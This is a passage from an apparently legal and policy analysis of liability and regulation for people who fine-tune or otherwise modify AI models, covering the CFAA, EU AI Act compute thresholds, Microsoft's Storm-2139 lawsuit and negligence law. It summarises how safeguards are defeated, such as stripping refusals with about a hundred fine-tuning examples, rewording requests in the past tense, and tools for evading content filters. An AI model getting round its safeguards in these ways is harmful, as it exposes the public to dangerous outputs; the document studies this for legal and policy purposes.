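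Henderson and Lemley suggest that developers hold back because they have more to lose than to gain. Developers collect training data from other people's websites, sometimes against the sites' terms, so a developer that persuaded a court to enforce such terms strictly would help those websites sue it. A loss would weaken everyone's terms, including the developer's own. Legal costs are unlikely to explain the restraint, given the size of the companies.

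An individual who can't afford a lawyer may obey a developer's threatening letter whether or not the developer would win in court. A developer could also rely on its trademark, which does not depend on copyright in the weights. Meta lets people who modify its models use the name "Llama" only as the licence requires, so someone who kept using the name after losing the licence could face a separate trademark claim.

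### Getting into a closed model

A person who modifies a closed model has to use the developer's computers or steal the weights, so criminal law becomes relevant. In *Van Buren*, the US Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the American hacking statute, and a forbidden purpose alone is not enough to violate it.

Some scholars argue that a model's safeguards could be a barrier that the CFAA protects. On this view, a person who removes the model's refusals gains access to a part of it that the developer had closed off. Henderson and Lemley consider this argument strained even when someone uses a prompt to get around a closed model's safeguards. The argument is even harder to defend for a downloaded model, because the developer has already handed over every part of it.

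The covert attack on GPT-4 described earlier is a harder case, because the researchers hid what they were doing but used a fine-tuning service that OpenAI had opened to them. If Henderson and Lemley are right, a hostile customer who did this would break a contract and probably lose the account, but would not be a hacker.

The risk rises after the developer withdraws its permission. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that a company broke the CFAA by continuing to collect data from Facebook after Facebook sent it a letter telling it to stop. The decision is older than *Van Buren*, but it suggests that a banned customer who returns under another name faces more legal risk than a customer who breaks the terms once.

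The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to make a computer do something in order to gain access to a program or data, if the access is unauthorised and the person knows it. Access is unauthorised if the person entitled to control access has not consented to access of that kind. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, and the prosecution does not have to prove damage or gain.

English courts may find access unauthorised even if no technical barrier prevented it. In 1999 the House of Lords held that an American Express employee's access to customer accounts not assigned to her was unauthorised, although the computer system let her open any account. A developer's written terms might set a similar limit if they define what a customer may access, and not only what the customer may do with it. The offence also requires the person to know that the access is unauthorised, which would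 protect many people who had never read the terms.

Section 1201 of the US copyright statute forbids bypassing a technical measure, such as a password or encryption, that controls access to a copyrighted work. It also forbids supplying tools made for that purpose. Henderson and Lemley doubt that a model's refusals qualify as such a measure. People get past refusals by accident while fine-tuning, or by rewording a request in the past tense, and refusals restrict what a model produces more than they restrict access to it. If the weights have no copyright, there may also be no copyrighted work for the refusals to protect.

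The US Copyright Office came to a similar view in 2024. Researchers, supported by the Department of Justice, had asked for an exemption from section 1201 for research on AI models. According to Henderson and Lemley, the Office answered that they did not need one, because getting around a model's safeguards, even by fine-tuning, is not circumvention under the section. Courts can disagree, but even then a violation is a crime only if it is wilful and for commercial advantage or private financial gain, which would exclude a hobbyist who gives her work away.

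Trade-secret law is better suited to stolen weights, because a closed model's weights are valuable and secret, and taking them from the developer's servers is improper. US federal law punishes the theft of a trade secret with up to ten years in prison. It also covers people who knowingly receive a stolen secret, if they intend to benefit someone other than the owner and know that the owner will be harmed. Someone who retrained a stolen model could therefore commit a crime without having broken into anything. English law mostly leaves the misuse of secrets to civil claims, although breaking into the servers would itself be a crime.

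Trade secret protection lasts only as long as the information stays secret. A developer that publishes its weights gives up this protection, and one whose weights have leaked widely may have trouble arguing that they are still secret. American law also allows reverse engineering, which means working out a secret by studying a lawfully obtained product. Henderson and Lemley think it is unclear whether distillation counts, and courts are split on whether a contract can forbid reverse engineering.

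In American law, breaching a developer's terms is usually a crime only if the person enters a system that is closed to them or handles weights they know were stolen. Someone who may lawfully use a model does not normally commit a crime by breaking a rule about how to use it. The law is less certain in England, where exceeding a limit on permission may be a crime even if no password enforces that limit.

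### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

Microsoft's lawsuit against a group it calls Storm-2139 is a civil case, but the conduct it alleges falls on the criminal side of that line. Microsoft sued in federal court in Virginia in December 2024. The following month, Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* reported that a judge had allowed Microsoft to seize a website connected with the scheme.

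Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), filed on 27 February 2025, alleges that the defendants used stolen customer credentials and purpose-built software to get into the Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models. They allegedly generated thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities who had not consented, and sold other people access along with instructions. Microsoft also alleges that the software helped users find ways around the content filters. It does not allege that anyone fine-tuned a model or changed its weights.

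In *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), Microsoft named four people as the main developers of the tools: Arian Yadegarnia of Iran, Alan Krysiak of the United Kingdom, Ricky Yuen of Hong Kong and Phát Phùng Tấn of Vietnam. It said it wanted to stop them, dismantle their operation and deter others. Microsoft had not proved these accusations when it published the names.

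The amended complaint contains seven claims:

- **Hacking.** The defendants entered Microsoft's computers without authorisation, in breach of the CFAA, and caused losses well above the $5,000 that the statute requires for such a claim.
- **Bypassing a digital lock.** They used stolen keys to get past the system that controls access to Microsoft's copyrighted software, in breach of section 1201.
- **Supplying tools to bypass it.** This is a separate claim under the same section.
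- **False designation of origin.** The images contained hidden data naming Microsoft as their source, which could mislead people.
- **Racketeering.** The defendants ran a continuing enterprise that committed fraud, for which Microsoft can ask for triple damages.
- **Trespass to chattels.** They interfered with Microsoft's property, namely its computers.
- **Interference with contracts.** They used up services that Microsoft's customers had paid for.

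The damages could be large for an individual. Section 1201 allows $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention, and Microsoft alleges at least 2,500 acts, so that claim alone could come to between $500,000 and $6.25 million.

Most of the obstacles that Henderson and Lemley describe do not arise in Microsoft's case. The defendants allegedly used stolen access keys to get into a system that Microsoft had restricted, and Microsoft claims copyright in the software around the model rather than in the model's weights. Microsoft's trespass claim is more doubtful. California's highest court requires proof of injury to the computer itself or to the owner's legal interest in it, and courts applying that rule have rejected similar claims, but Microsoft relies on Virginia law.

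Microsoft argues in its complaint that the defendants gained access to closed parts of its software by defeating its content filters, as well as by using stolen keys. If a court agreed, the ruling could matter beyond this case, because it would come close to treating a safety filter as a digital lock, which is hard to reconcile with the Copyright Office's position. But the ruling would concern filters on Microsoft's own servers, and a developer could not easily extend it to the refusals inside a downloaded model.

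Microsoft also sued three users for allegedly gaining unauthorised access, although by its own account they did not appear to have made any images that broke its rules. It dropped its claims against another defendant, who lives in Illinois, to avoid complications if criminal proceedings took place at the same time, but kept the right to bring them again.

### A safe harbour for researchers

Like hostile modifiers, safety researchers often try to defeat a model's safeguards, sometimes by fine-tuning, but they do so to test how well the safeguards work. Many terms of service forbid this. In late 2023 Midjourney warned its users that if they knowingly infringed someone's intellectual property and it cost the company money, it would "come find You and collect that money from You". At the time, researchers were investigating whether image models could produce infringing pictures. According to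 Henderson and Lemley, Midjourney removed the warning after they complained of its chilling effect.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposes that developers make two voluntary commitments. ("Red teaming" means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) In a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to take legal action against researchers who test its models in good faith and in the public interest, provided they follow established practices for disclosing security flaws. In a technical safe harbour, it would promise not to close their accounts for such testing. Researchers who depend on a closed model need the second promise as well, because a company can end their work by closing their accounts, without going to court.

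In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre and colleagues' most important condition for a legal safe harbour is that the company should not be the only judge of a researcher's good faith. Meta and Anthropic had already offered researchers some protection by March 2024, but each reserved that judgement to its own "sole discretion". A researcher who embarrassed the company therefore could not be sure of keeping the protection when they most needed it.

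A company can waive only its own claims, so it can't rule out prosecution, although since 2022 the US Department of Justice has told its prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research. The safe harbour also wouldn't protect everyone who modifies a model with good intentions. A researcher who strips a model's safeguards, measures the result and reports it to the developer fits the proposal well. Publishing the stripped weights would be much harder to reconcile with careful disclosure, and the proposal would not cover the hobbyist, who was not testing anything.

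## Regulatory duties and the size of modification that triggers them

A developer can promise not to sue someone who modifies its model, but it cannot release that person from duties owed to a public authority. In the European Union, those duties depend mainly on how much the person has changed the model, which the European Commission measures by the computing power used for the modification. Under American state laws, they depend mostly on the size of the company. Almost every individual falls below both kinds of threshold, including people who deliberately remove a model's safeguards.

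### How a modifier becomes a provider in the EU

The AI Act sets duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can competently perform many different tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain when someone who modifies such a model counts as a provider.

The first condition is that the model is general-purpose. The European Commission's indicator is that training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps, and that the model can generate language or turn text into images or video. The Commission says models with about a billion parameters typically need that much computing. A larger model may still be too specialised to qualify, and a smaller one may be versatile enough. The hobbyist's model, with 30 billion parameters, is well above that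 size. Calling it a fiction tool would not change its classification, because it can still answer questions about other subjects.

The duties apply only if the modifier also places the model on the EU market, which means being the first to make it available there. Offering it as a free download can count. A modifier who keeps the file on her own computer and uses it only for herself has not placed it on the market.

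Finally, the modification must significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, according to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. Systemic risk is the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models, and the Act presumes that a model has the capabilities that create this risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The main sign of a significant change is that the modification used more than a third of the computing used to train the original model.

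Many developers do not publish that figure. If a modifier cannot know or estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other model. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* lists these fixed thresholds without that condition, but Slaughter and May and CMS's *General-purpose AI models* both treat them as a fallback.

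It is unclear how firm the one-third computing threshold is. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that computing is not the only criterion, so a modifier might become a provider with less. The Commission's public explanation, however, says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they use more than a third. The difference matters for someone who spends a few dollars removing the safeguards from a very powerful model, which arguably changes its systemic risk but uses hardly any computing.

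The guidelines do not bind the courts, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them, so for now it is unlikely to act against someone whose modification falls far below the threshold.

Orrick notes that the guidelines also do not specify whether several smaller modifications by the same person are added together. The Commission's consultation draft addressed a related loophole, in which companies could divide up the development of a powerful model to avoid the rules. Under that draft, a modifier would become a provider if the original training and the modification together crossed 10^25 FLOP for the first time.

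### The hobbyist's numbers

A common rule of thumb is that training compute is about 6 × parameters × tokens. For each token, the program performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how to adjust the weights.

Suppose the original developer trained the hobbyist's model on 15 trillion tokens. That took 6 × 30 billion × 15 trillion = 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, and a third of it is 9 × 10^23. Her fine-tune on 10 million tokens takes 6 × 30 billion × 10 million = 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP, which is 500,000 times too little to make her a provider. The table compares this with other amounts of training on the same model, using a single chip that performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second and ignoring memory limits:

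| Training | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Time on one chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training | 15 trillion | 2.7 × 10^24 | 214 years |
| One-third line | 5 trillion | 9 × 10^23 | 71 years |
| Fallback line, if the original compute were unknown | 185 billion | 3.3 × 10^22 | 2.6 years |
| The hobbyist's fine-tune | 10 million | 1.8 × 10^18 | 75 minutes |
| Removing refusals with 100 examples of 500 tokens | 50,000 | 9 × 10^15 | 23 seconds |

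The 75-minute estimate is a best case. The earlier estimate of five hours came from a real training run, in which the chips worked at about a quarter of the speed assumed here. Training on the novels three times would take three times as much computing and still leave her far below the threshold. Reaching it would cost her well over a million dollars in rented chips.

Removing refusals takes the least compute of any change in the table and is probably the most dangerous. Editing the weights directly would not count towards the threshold.

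Because the threshold is a fraction of the compute used to train the original model, it also rises with the size of that model. Someone who spends 10^23 FLOP modifying a model becomes a provider if the original took 2 × 10^23 FLOP to train, but not if it took 9 × 10^24, even though changes to the larger, more capable model are more likely to be dangerous.

A fixed limit would avoid this oddity. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, a paper from the research institute MIRI, describes a proposal by MIRI's governance team for an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence. The agreement would prohibit using more than 10^23 FLOP to train a model further after its main training, whatever the model's size. The hobbyist's fine-tune would also fall below this limit, by a factor of about 55,000.

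### What a provider has to do

If a modification is large enough, the modifier takes on a provider's duties, but the Commission limits those duties to the modification. The modifier must document the changes and the new training data for the authorities, inform people who build the model into their own products, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

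The Act exempts a provider from preparing the technical documentation, supplying the information for product builders and appointing the representative if she publishes the weights under a free and open-source licence and does not charge for the model. The European Commission requires a licence that allows people to access, use, modify and distribute the model. A modifier may be unable to offer such a licence, because she cannot grant freedoms that the original licence withholds. The hobbyist could probably use the exemption if she had started from DeepSeek's R1, which has an MIT licence. She would have a much weaker case with a model under Meta's licence, which bans some uses and imposes naming rules.

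The duties to have a copyright policy and publish a training summary still apply under the exemption. These could be the most uncomfortable duties for someone like the hobbyist, because she would have to disclose publicly that she had used eighty novels, including any whose authors had not agreed.

None of these duties would require her to check whether the model still refuses dangerous requests. Only providers of systemic-risk models must evaluate and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. They must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets the 10^25 threshold, and the open-source exemption does not apply to them. An individual who somehow became the provider of a modified systemic-risk model would struggle to comply with any of these rules, which are designed for companies with safety staff.

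The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The Act sets the maximum at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A person with no turnover could therefore in theory be fined up to €15 million, but the Commission must keep fines proportionate.

### High-risk uses and hobby projects

The Act treats models and systems differently. A system is what people use, for example a recruitment program with a model inside it. Some systems are "high-risk" because of their purpose, such as helping to decide who gets a job or a loan. Their providers must manage risks, keep records and show that the system meets the Act's requirements before selling it.

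Article 25 determines when somebody else takes over those duties. A person becomes the provider of a high-risk system by putting their own name on it, substantially modifying it, or giving an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. A substantial modification is a change that the original provider did not plan for in its assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's purpose. Article 25 does not mention computing power, so a few minutes of fine-tuning could count as a substantial modification.

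In Hacker and Holweg's example, a personnel department uses ChatGPT for an initial screening of a few job applicants. In their view, the company immediately becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if staff check the results by hand. The hobbyist's fiction tool is not high-risk, so Article 25 does not affect her. A stranger who downloaded her model and used it to rank job applicants would take on the provider's duties.

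Hacker and Holweg argue that the branding rule should apply to general-purpose models by analogy. A company that called someone else's model "PromptCompany-GPT" would become its provider even if it changed nothing in the model. They would exempt invented names such as "UnicornGPT", which do not suggest who made the model. An individual could easily avoid becoming a provider this way, unless she publishes the model under her own name.

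Article 2(10) of the Act exempts people who use AI systems for purely personal, non-professional activities, but only from the duties of deployers, the Act's term for those who use a system. The exemption covers a hobbyist who writes stories at home with a modified model. A hobbyist who publishes the model is supplying it to others and can therefore count as a provider, since that definition includes individuals and covers models given away for free.

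The hobbyist's better argument is that she did not supply the model commercially. Under the Act, a person makes a model available on the market only by supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays. The Blue Guide, the Commission's general guide to EU product law, states that occasional supplies by hobbyists should not normally count as commercial. If that also applies to AI models, a person who uploads one fine-tune for fun is not a provider, however much computing she used. The argument would be harder to make for someone who releases a new model every week and earns money from donations or advertising.

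A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that a regulation amending the Act took effect on 27 July 2026. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, the regulation delayed the high-risk duties by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for uses such as recruitment, and by 12 months, to 2 August 2028, for AI in regulated products such as machinery. It did not roll back anything already in force, so the duties of general-purpose model providers still apply. The one-third threshold is in the guidelines, not the Act, so the Commission could change it without new legislation.

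The amendments also prohibited two uses of AI: making sexual images of people who have not consented, and making child sexual abuse material. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) gives 2 December 2026 as the date the prohibitions start to apply. They apply regardless of how much computing is used.

### Company size in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to "frontier" models, whose training took more than 10^26 FLOP. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total, but the law covers only people who themselves used, or intended to use, that much computing. Someone who downloads such a model and fine-tunes it with less computing therefore has no duties under SB 53. The law's heaviest requirements, including a published safety framework, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

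New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, as amended, also applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Illinois's SB 315 and most of the bills pending in Congress are aimed at large companies too. A proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar instead defines the models it covers by what they can do.

An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, set explicit thresholds for fine-tuning. It covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million to train. A fine-tuned version of such a model would have counted as a new covered model only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million. Otherwise it would have been a "derivative" of the original, for which the original developer kept some responsibility. The cost threshold would have protected small modifiers as computing became cheaper, since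 a hobbyist might one day be able to afford 3 × 10^25 FLOP for less than $10 million.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it regulated only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be equally or more dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether people used a model in risky settings. The laws that followed in California and New York still rely on size. These laws are easier to defend as rules for large companies than as a judgement about which models are dangerous.

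The UK has no comparable rule. In 2024 the government announced plans to regulate the developers of the most powerful models, but its September 2026 AI update did not list a bill to do so.

### What a threshold can measure

Williams and colleagues suggest that any criterion for deciding which modifiers to regulate should track risk closely, be easy to measure, be hard to game and avoid covering too many people. None of the criteria they examine meets all four requirements.

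Computing power is a popular threshold mainly because developers can measure it, often before training starts. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) adds that it tracks risk, because models trained with more computing tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more harm. That link is becoming weaker. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* notes that training a model to reason step by step often improves it more per unit of computing than other late-stage training does. A simple count of training computing may also miss what developers spend on processes such as distillation, and better tools can make a finished model more capable.

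These criticisms concern how well computing predicts a model's abilities. A more basic problem with modifications is that the amount of computing used measures the effort behind a change but is a poor guide to the result. The hobbyist's harmless improvement in style takes 200 times as much computing as the removal of refusals in the earlier table.

| What the law measures | Example | Can a modifier know it beforehand? | Does it catch a cheap removal of safeguards? |
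|---|---|---|---|
| Computing used for the change | The EU's one-third line | Yes | No |
| Money | SB 1047's $10 million line for fine-tuning | Yes | No |
| Capability of the original | A rule for every modifier of a very powerful model | Yes, if the developer publishes enough | Yes, along with every harmless change |
| Capability of the result | Scores on tests of dangerous skills | No | It depends on how the tests treat refusals |
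| Added risk | The proposals by Hacker and Holweg and Williams and colleagues | Partly | Often |

A rule that compares test scores before and after a modification would have to specify how the original model is tested. Removing a model's safeguards does not give it new capabilities, but the modified version will appear far more capable of harm if the regulator tests the original with its refusals in place. If the regulator first finds a way around those refusals, the two versions may score the same.

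Regulators could also base duties on the type of training data, for example by covering anyone who fine-tunes a model on material about biological or chemical weapons. Williams and colleagues doubt that anyone can draw a clear line between such material and ordinary biology. This rule would also miss accidental loss of safeguards, which happens with harmless data.

Other industries often regulate a modification according to its effect rather than the resources used to make it. In the United States and the EU, a company that wants to fit a new part to a certified aircraft needs a supplemental certificate, and must show that the whole aircraft is still safe with the part installed. Changes that do not noticeably affect characteristics such as weight, balance or structural strength count as minor. Williams and colleagues think regulators could sort AI modifications in a similar way. However,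 fewer people modify aircraft than AI models, and an aircraft needs a certificate before anyone may fly it commercially, while a modified AI model can be released for public download without approval.

### Tests based on risk

Hacker and Holweg propose a compromise between measuring the amount of computing used and assessing risk. They considered treating every fine-tune as substantial until testing showed otherwise, which would suit the Act's focus on risk but burden many modifiers who cannot run such tests. They also considered relying on the amount of computing alone, which would be simple but would miss small changes with large effects.

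The proposed hybrid test keeps the one-third computing threshold and adds a "consequence scan", a short structured review of what could go wrong, based on an engineering method that ranks possible failures by severity, frequency and ease of detection. A modifier would become a provider if either the computing used or the scan indicated a substantial change, unless there was extensive evidence to the contrary. If the added risk were systemic, the modifier would also take on the safety duties for systemic-risk models.

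The scan can also cover changes that involve no training. Connecting a model to an ordinary company archive would normally be harmless, but connecting it to a nuclear regulator's files could make the modifier a provider. In the example of the falsely accused law professor, the modifier used news reports about real people, so a scan would have revealed the danger to their reputations even though the fine-tune was small.

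The hybrid test works well when someone removes safeguards deliberately, because anyone who trains a model on a hundred examples of compliance with harmful requests will have trouble claiming that a scan showed no major risk. It works less well for the hobbyist who trains a model on eighty novels. A scan of her data and purpose would probably find no major risk, since nothing in the novels suggests that the model will start answering questions about explosives. To detect an accidental loss of safeguards, she would have to test the finished model, which brings back much of the burden that Hacker and Holweg wanted to avoid.

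The test also has a weak legal basis, because Article 25 mentions only high-risk systems and Hacker and Holweg extend it to general-purpose models by analogy. They rely on a recital that limits a provider's obligations after fine-tuning to the modification, but recitals explain the law and do not themselves create duties. They argue that this limit would make little sense if it applied only to original developers, who often do not know that anyone has fine-tuned their model. They also argue that, without the extension, if an organisation trained a systemic-risk model on hate speech, the original developer would not be responsible for the change and the organisation would have no duty to assess it. This gap is a good reason to change the law, but a court may be reluctant to impose duties and fines on an individual by analogy.

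Williams and colleagues would instead write new rules, but only as a fallback. Modifiers would have duties only if the original model was already regulated. They would then be covered if they intentionally or knowingly made significant changes to its safeguards, however little computing this took, or if they had other reasons to believe that their changes could have created an unacceptable risk. Those reasons might include a warning from the original developer, a large improvement in tasks relevant to dangerous fields, or the use of a great deal of computing. Williams and colleagues suggest that the computing threshold could initially be as high as 10% of the one that brings original models under regulation.

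Covered modifiers would have to register with an authority and describe the model, the changes and the intended use. They would also have to show either that the risk is still acceptable or that they have reduced it, perhaps by adding safeguards or restricting who can use the model. Williams and colleagues would allow an exemption if the original developer had shown that the model could not pose an unacceptable risk even without safeguards.

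This proposal deals with a change that takes little compute more directly than any compute threshold, because it is based on what the modifier did to the safeguards. It would cover the hobbyist's model if lawmakers set the threshold for original models at 10^23 FLOP, but not if they set it at 10^25 or 10^26. Her duties would then depend on what she knew. She would have to register if she tested the model, noticed that it refused less and uploaded it anyway, but she might have no duties at all if she never tested it.

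Such a rule could discourage people from testing their models, since a modifier who finds nothing has less to report. The proposal's reference to "reasons to believe" reduces this problem, because a modifier could not ignore a clear warning. But if original developers put a general warning about accidental losses on every model, almost everyone who fine-tuned a regulated model would have a reason to suspect a problem, and the rule could cover thousands of people it was meant to exclude.

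## Civil liability when a modified model causes harm

A person harmed by a modified model can sue whoever modified it, even if the modifier is far below every regulatory threshold. In a negligence claim, the court would ask whether the modifier was careless, and in a product liability claim, whether the model was defective. It would not start from how much computing the modifier used.

There appears to be no reported judgment in the United States, the EU or the UK on whether an individual who fine-tuned someone else's model must pay for the harm it caused. The London barristers' chambers 4 Pump Court noted in July 2026 that few cases on AI harms of any kind had reached the courts (*The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms*). Lawyers therefore have to reason from older cases about machines, guns, stolen vehicles and magazine advertisements.

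### A negligence claim against the hobbyist

Suppose a stranger downloads the hobbyist's fiction model, gets bomb-making instructions from it and injures a passer-by with the bomb. If the passer-by sues the hobbyist, he has to show that she owed him a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused his injury, that this kind of harm was foreseeable, and that the bomber's crime does not break the causal link between her conduct and the injury.

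The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's legal statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, now gives English lawyers some guidance on such claims. It covers harms that nobody caused deliberately. The statement is not law, but Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* notes that English judges have adopted the Taskforce's earlier statements on other technologies. According to Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*, negligence often determines who pays when no contract covers the loss, as in the passer-by's case.

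Whether the hobbyist owed a duty depends partly on the type of harm. People who put something dangerous into circulation generally owe a duty to those it may physically injure. Courts in England and the United States are much less willing to recognise a duty to prevent purely financial loss, so someone who lost their savings to a fraudster using the model would probably be unable to show that the hobbyist owed them a duty.

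Whether the hobbyist breached her duty of care depends on what a reasonable person in her position would have done. In *Wells v Cooper* (1958), a householder fitted a door handle that came off in a visitor's hand, and the visitor fell. The English Court of Appeal expected the care of a reasonably competent carpenter doing a small household job, not that of a professional working under contract, and found the householder not liable. By that standard, the hobbyist would not have to test her model as thoroughly as a large company would. But a court could expect a competent amateur to know that fine-tuning often weakens refusals, to run a free safety test and to report the result on the download page. If she did this and saw no change, she was probably careful enough, even though single tests are unreliable.

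Publishing a model that makes mistakes is not automatically careless. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a radio host sued after ChatGPT generated a false statement that he had embezzled money. A Georgia court rejected his claim, partly because OpenAI had worked to reduce such errors and had warned users about them.

The passer-by must also prove that the harm would not have happened without the modification. In the guard-model experiment described earlier, harmless fine-tuning raised the success rate of attacks from 9.2% to 17.1%. If that were the only evidence, the chance that a given successful attack was due to the fine-tuning would be (17.1 − 9.2) / 17.1, or 46%. A claimant needs more than 50%, so he would narrowly lose. This kind of evidence is generally enough on its own only if the modification more than doubled the success rate.

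Hacker and Holweg suggest keeping a copy of the original model and testing it on the same input, which may provide better evidence. If the original refused the bomber's request in 98 runs out of 100 and the hobbyist's version answered it in 80, the passer-by would have a strong case that the hobbyist's changes produced the answer. The hobbyist could still argue that the bomber would have found the instructions in a book or in one of the thousands of other models without safeguards.

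English courts sometimes relax the rule. If several causes combined to produce an injury, a claimant may succeed by proving that the defendant's carelessness materially contributed to it. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports that the Taskforce expanded its discussion of this approach in the final version of its statement. The approach suits harms that build up, such as a disease caused by dust from two sources. It would help the passer-by less, because without the fine-tuning the model either would have refused or would not have.

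Foreseeability is easier to prove, because the claimant need only show that harm of this general kind was foreseeable. Since 2023, researchers have published evidence that fine-tuning can accidentally reduce a model's safeguards. The hobbyist can argue that a violent crime is a remote result of training on novels, but this argument gets weaker as the research becomes better known.

His claim is most likely to fail because of the bomber's decision to commit a crime. In *Topp v London Country Bus* (1993), a bus company left a minibus unlocked with the key in the ignition, and a thief drove off in it and killed a cyclist. The English Court of Appeal held the company not liable. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court held that handgun makers owed no duty to people shot with illegally obtained guns, partly because so many other people stood between the makers and the victims.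 The hobbyist had even less control over who got her model.

There are exceptions. In *Smith v Littlewoods* (1987), Lord Goff gave the example of someone who stores fireworks in an unlocked shed, where trespassing children might set them off. The Taskforce accepts that a developer could be liable for creating a "source of danger", which A&O Shearman's *AI liability* lists among the findings that may surprise some readers. A court might treat a model without refusals as a similar danger, although most people use such a model for harmless purposes such as conversation. Enyo Law's *Liability in the age of AI* also ties responsibility for misuse to whether a person could and should have prevented it. A company that runs a closed model can block a dangerous customer, but a hobbyist who releases a modified model can't stop people from using it once they have downloaded it.

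The result could be different if no criminal were involved, because the modifier would have no outside wrongdoer to blame. Hacker and Holweg imagine, for example, a fine-tuned model that gives suicidal advice because its training left out important psychological warning signs. According to Enyo Law, the Taskforce considers developers liable for harm from an AI system acting autonomously unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable.

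### Advertising a model without safeguards

If the hobbyist advertised her model as having no safeguards, she could no longer say she didn't know they were gone. Breach and foreseeability would be easier to prove, but a court might still reject the claim because of the bomber's crime, depending on what she promised in the advertisement.

In two American cases against *Soldier of Fortune* magazine, liability for publishing an advertisement depended on how clearly its wording showed the danger. In *Eimann v. Soldier of Fortune* (1989), a man hired a killer through an advertisement in which former marines offered to take "high risk assignments". A federal appeals court overturned a $9.4 million award against the magazine because the wording was ambiguous and could have referred to lawful work. In *Braun v. Soldier of Fortune* (1992), the advertisement was headed "Gun for Hire" and said the advertiser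 would consider all jobs. Another appeals court upheld an award of about $4.4 million because the danger was clear from the advertisement.

"Uncensored model for adult fiction" is closer to the first advertisement, since many people have lawful reasons to want a model that doesn't refuse, while "Writes ransomware and never asks why" is closer to the second. A claimant would still have to prove factual causation, but evidence that a user chose the model because of the advertisement would help.

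### When a modifier becomes a manufacturer in the EU

Under product liability, an injured person does not have to prove carelessness. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) requires them to prove the damage, a defect and that the defect caused the damage. Software is a product under the directive, and a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 changed this date from 9 December, which many summaries still give.

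A person who modifies a product counts as its manufacturer if the modification is substantial and made outside the original manufacturer's control, and the person then supplies the product or puts it into service in the course of a commercial activity. Where product-safety rules set no threshold for a substantial modification, a change is substantial under the directive if it alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its first risk assessment, and also creates a new hazard, changes an existing one or increases the risk.

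This test does not mention computing power, so removing a model's refusals in a few seconds could qualify. A court that instead applied the AI Act's one-third computing threshold would exempt nearly every individual. Because the test also requires that the change be unforeseen, it is harder to treat people who strip out safeguards as manufacturers if the developer's risk assessment predicted that people would do so.

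The control condition is awkward for open-weight models. A modification is within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer "authorises or consents to" it, and most open-weight licences permit modification. On a literal reading, the original developer could remain responsible for every licensed fine-tune. A court might avoid this by requiring consent to the particular change. The recitals in the European Union's *Liability for defective products* (2024), the text of the directive put to final adoption, support a narrow view of consent. Under them, a manufacturer does not consent to another party's component merely by making it technically possible to connect one or by not prohibiting it. A licence that bans the removal of safeguards would give the developer a good argument that their removal was outside its control. The ban could protect the developer from product liability even if the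 developer could not enforce it against the modifier.

The hobbyist's case is simpler, because the directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. According to the recitals, putting such software on an open repository does not normally count as making it available on the market. The directive would apply if she charged a price or asked for users' personal data for most purposes other than improving the software. A model under Meta's licence may not qualify for the exclusion, just as it may not qualify for the AI Act's open-source exemption. Even then, the hobbyist should not be liable under the directive if her activity is not commercial, because a person who never placed a product on the market has a separate defence.

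If an individual releases a modified model for free and a company builds it into a product that it sells, the company rather than the individual is liable for defects in the model, because the individual never placed the model on the market.

A modifier who sells her work can escape liability by proving that the defect relates to a part of the product that her modification did not affect. This defence is easy to apply to a bicycle, where someone who fits an electric motor is not responsible if the original bell falls off. A neural network has no such obvious parts, since fine-tuning can slightly change every weight. A court could look at functions instead, and accept that a change in writing style did not affect the model's ability to read images. It could also ask whether the original model fails in the same way, which is the comparison Hacker and Holweg recommend. No court has yet ruled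 on this.

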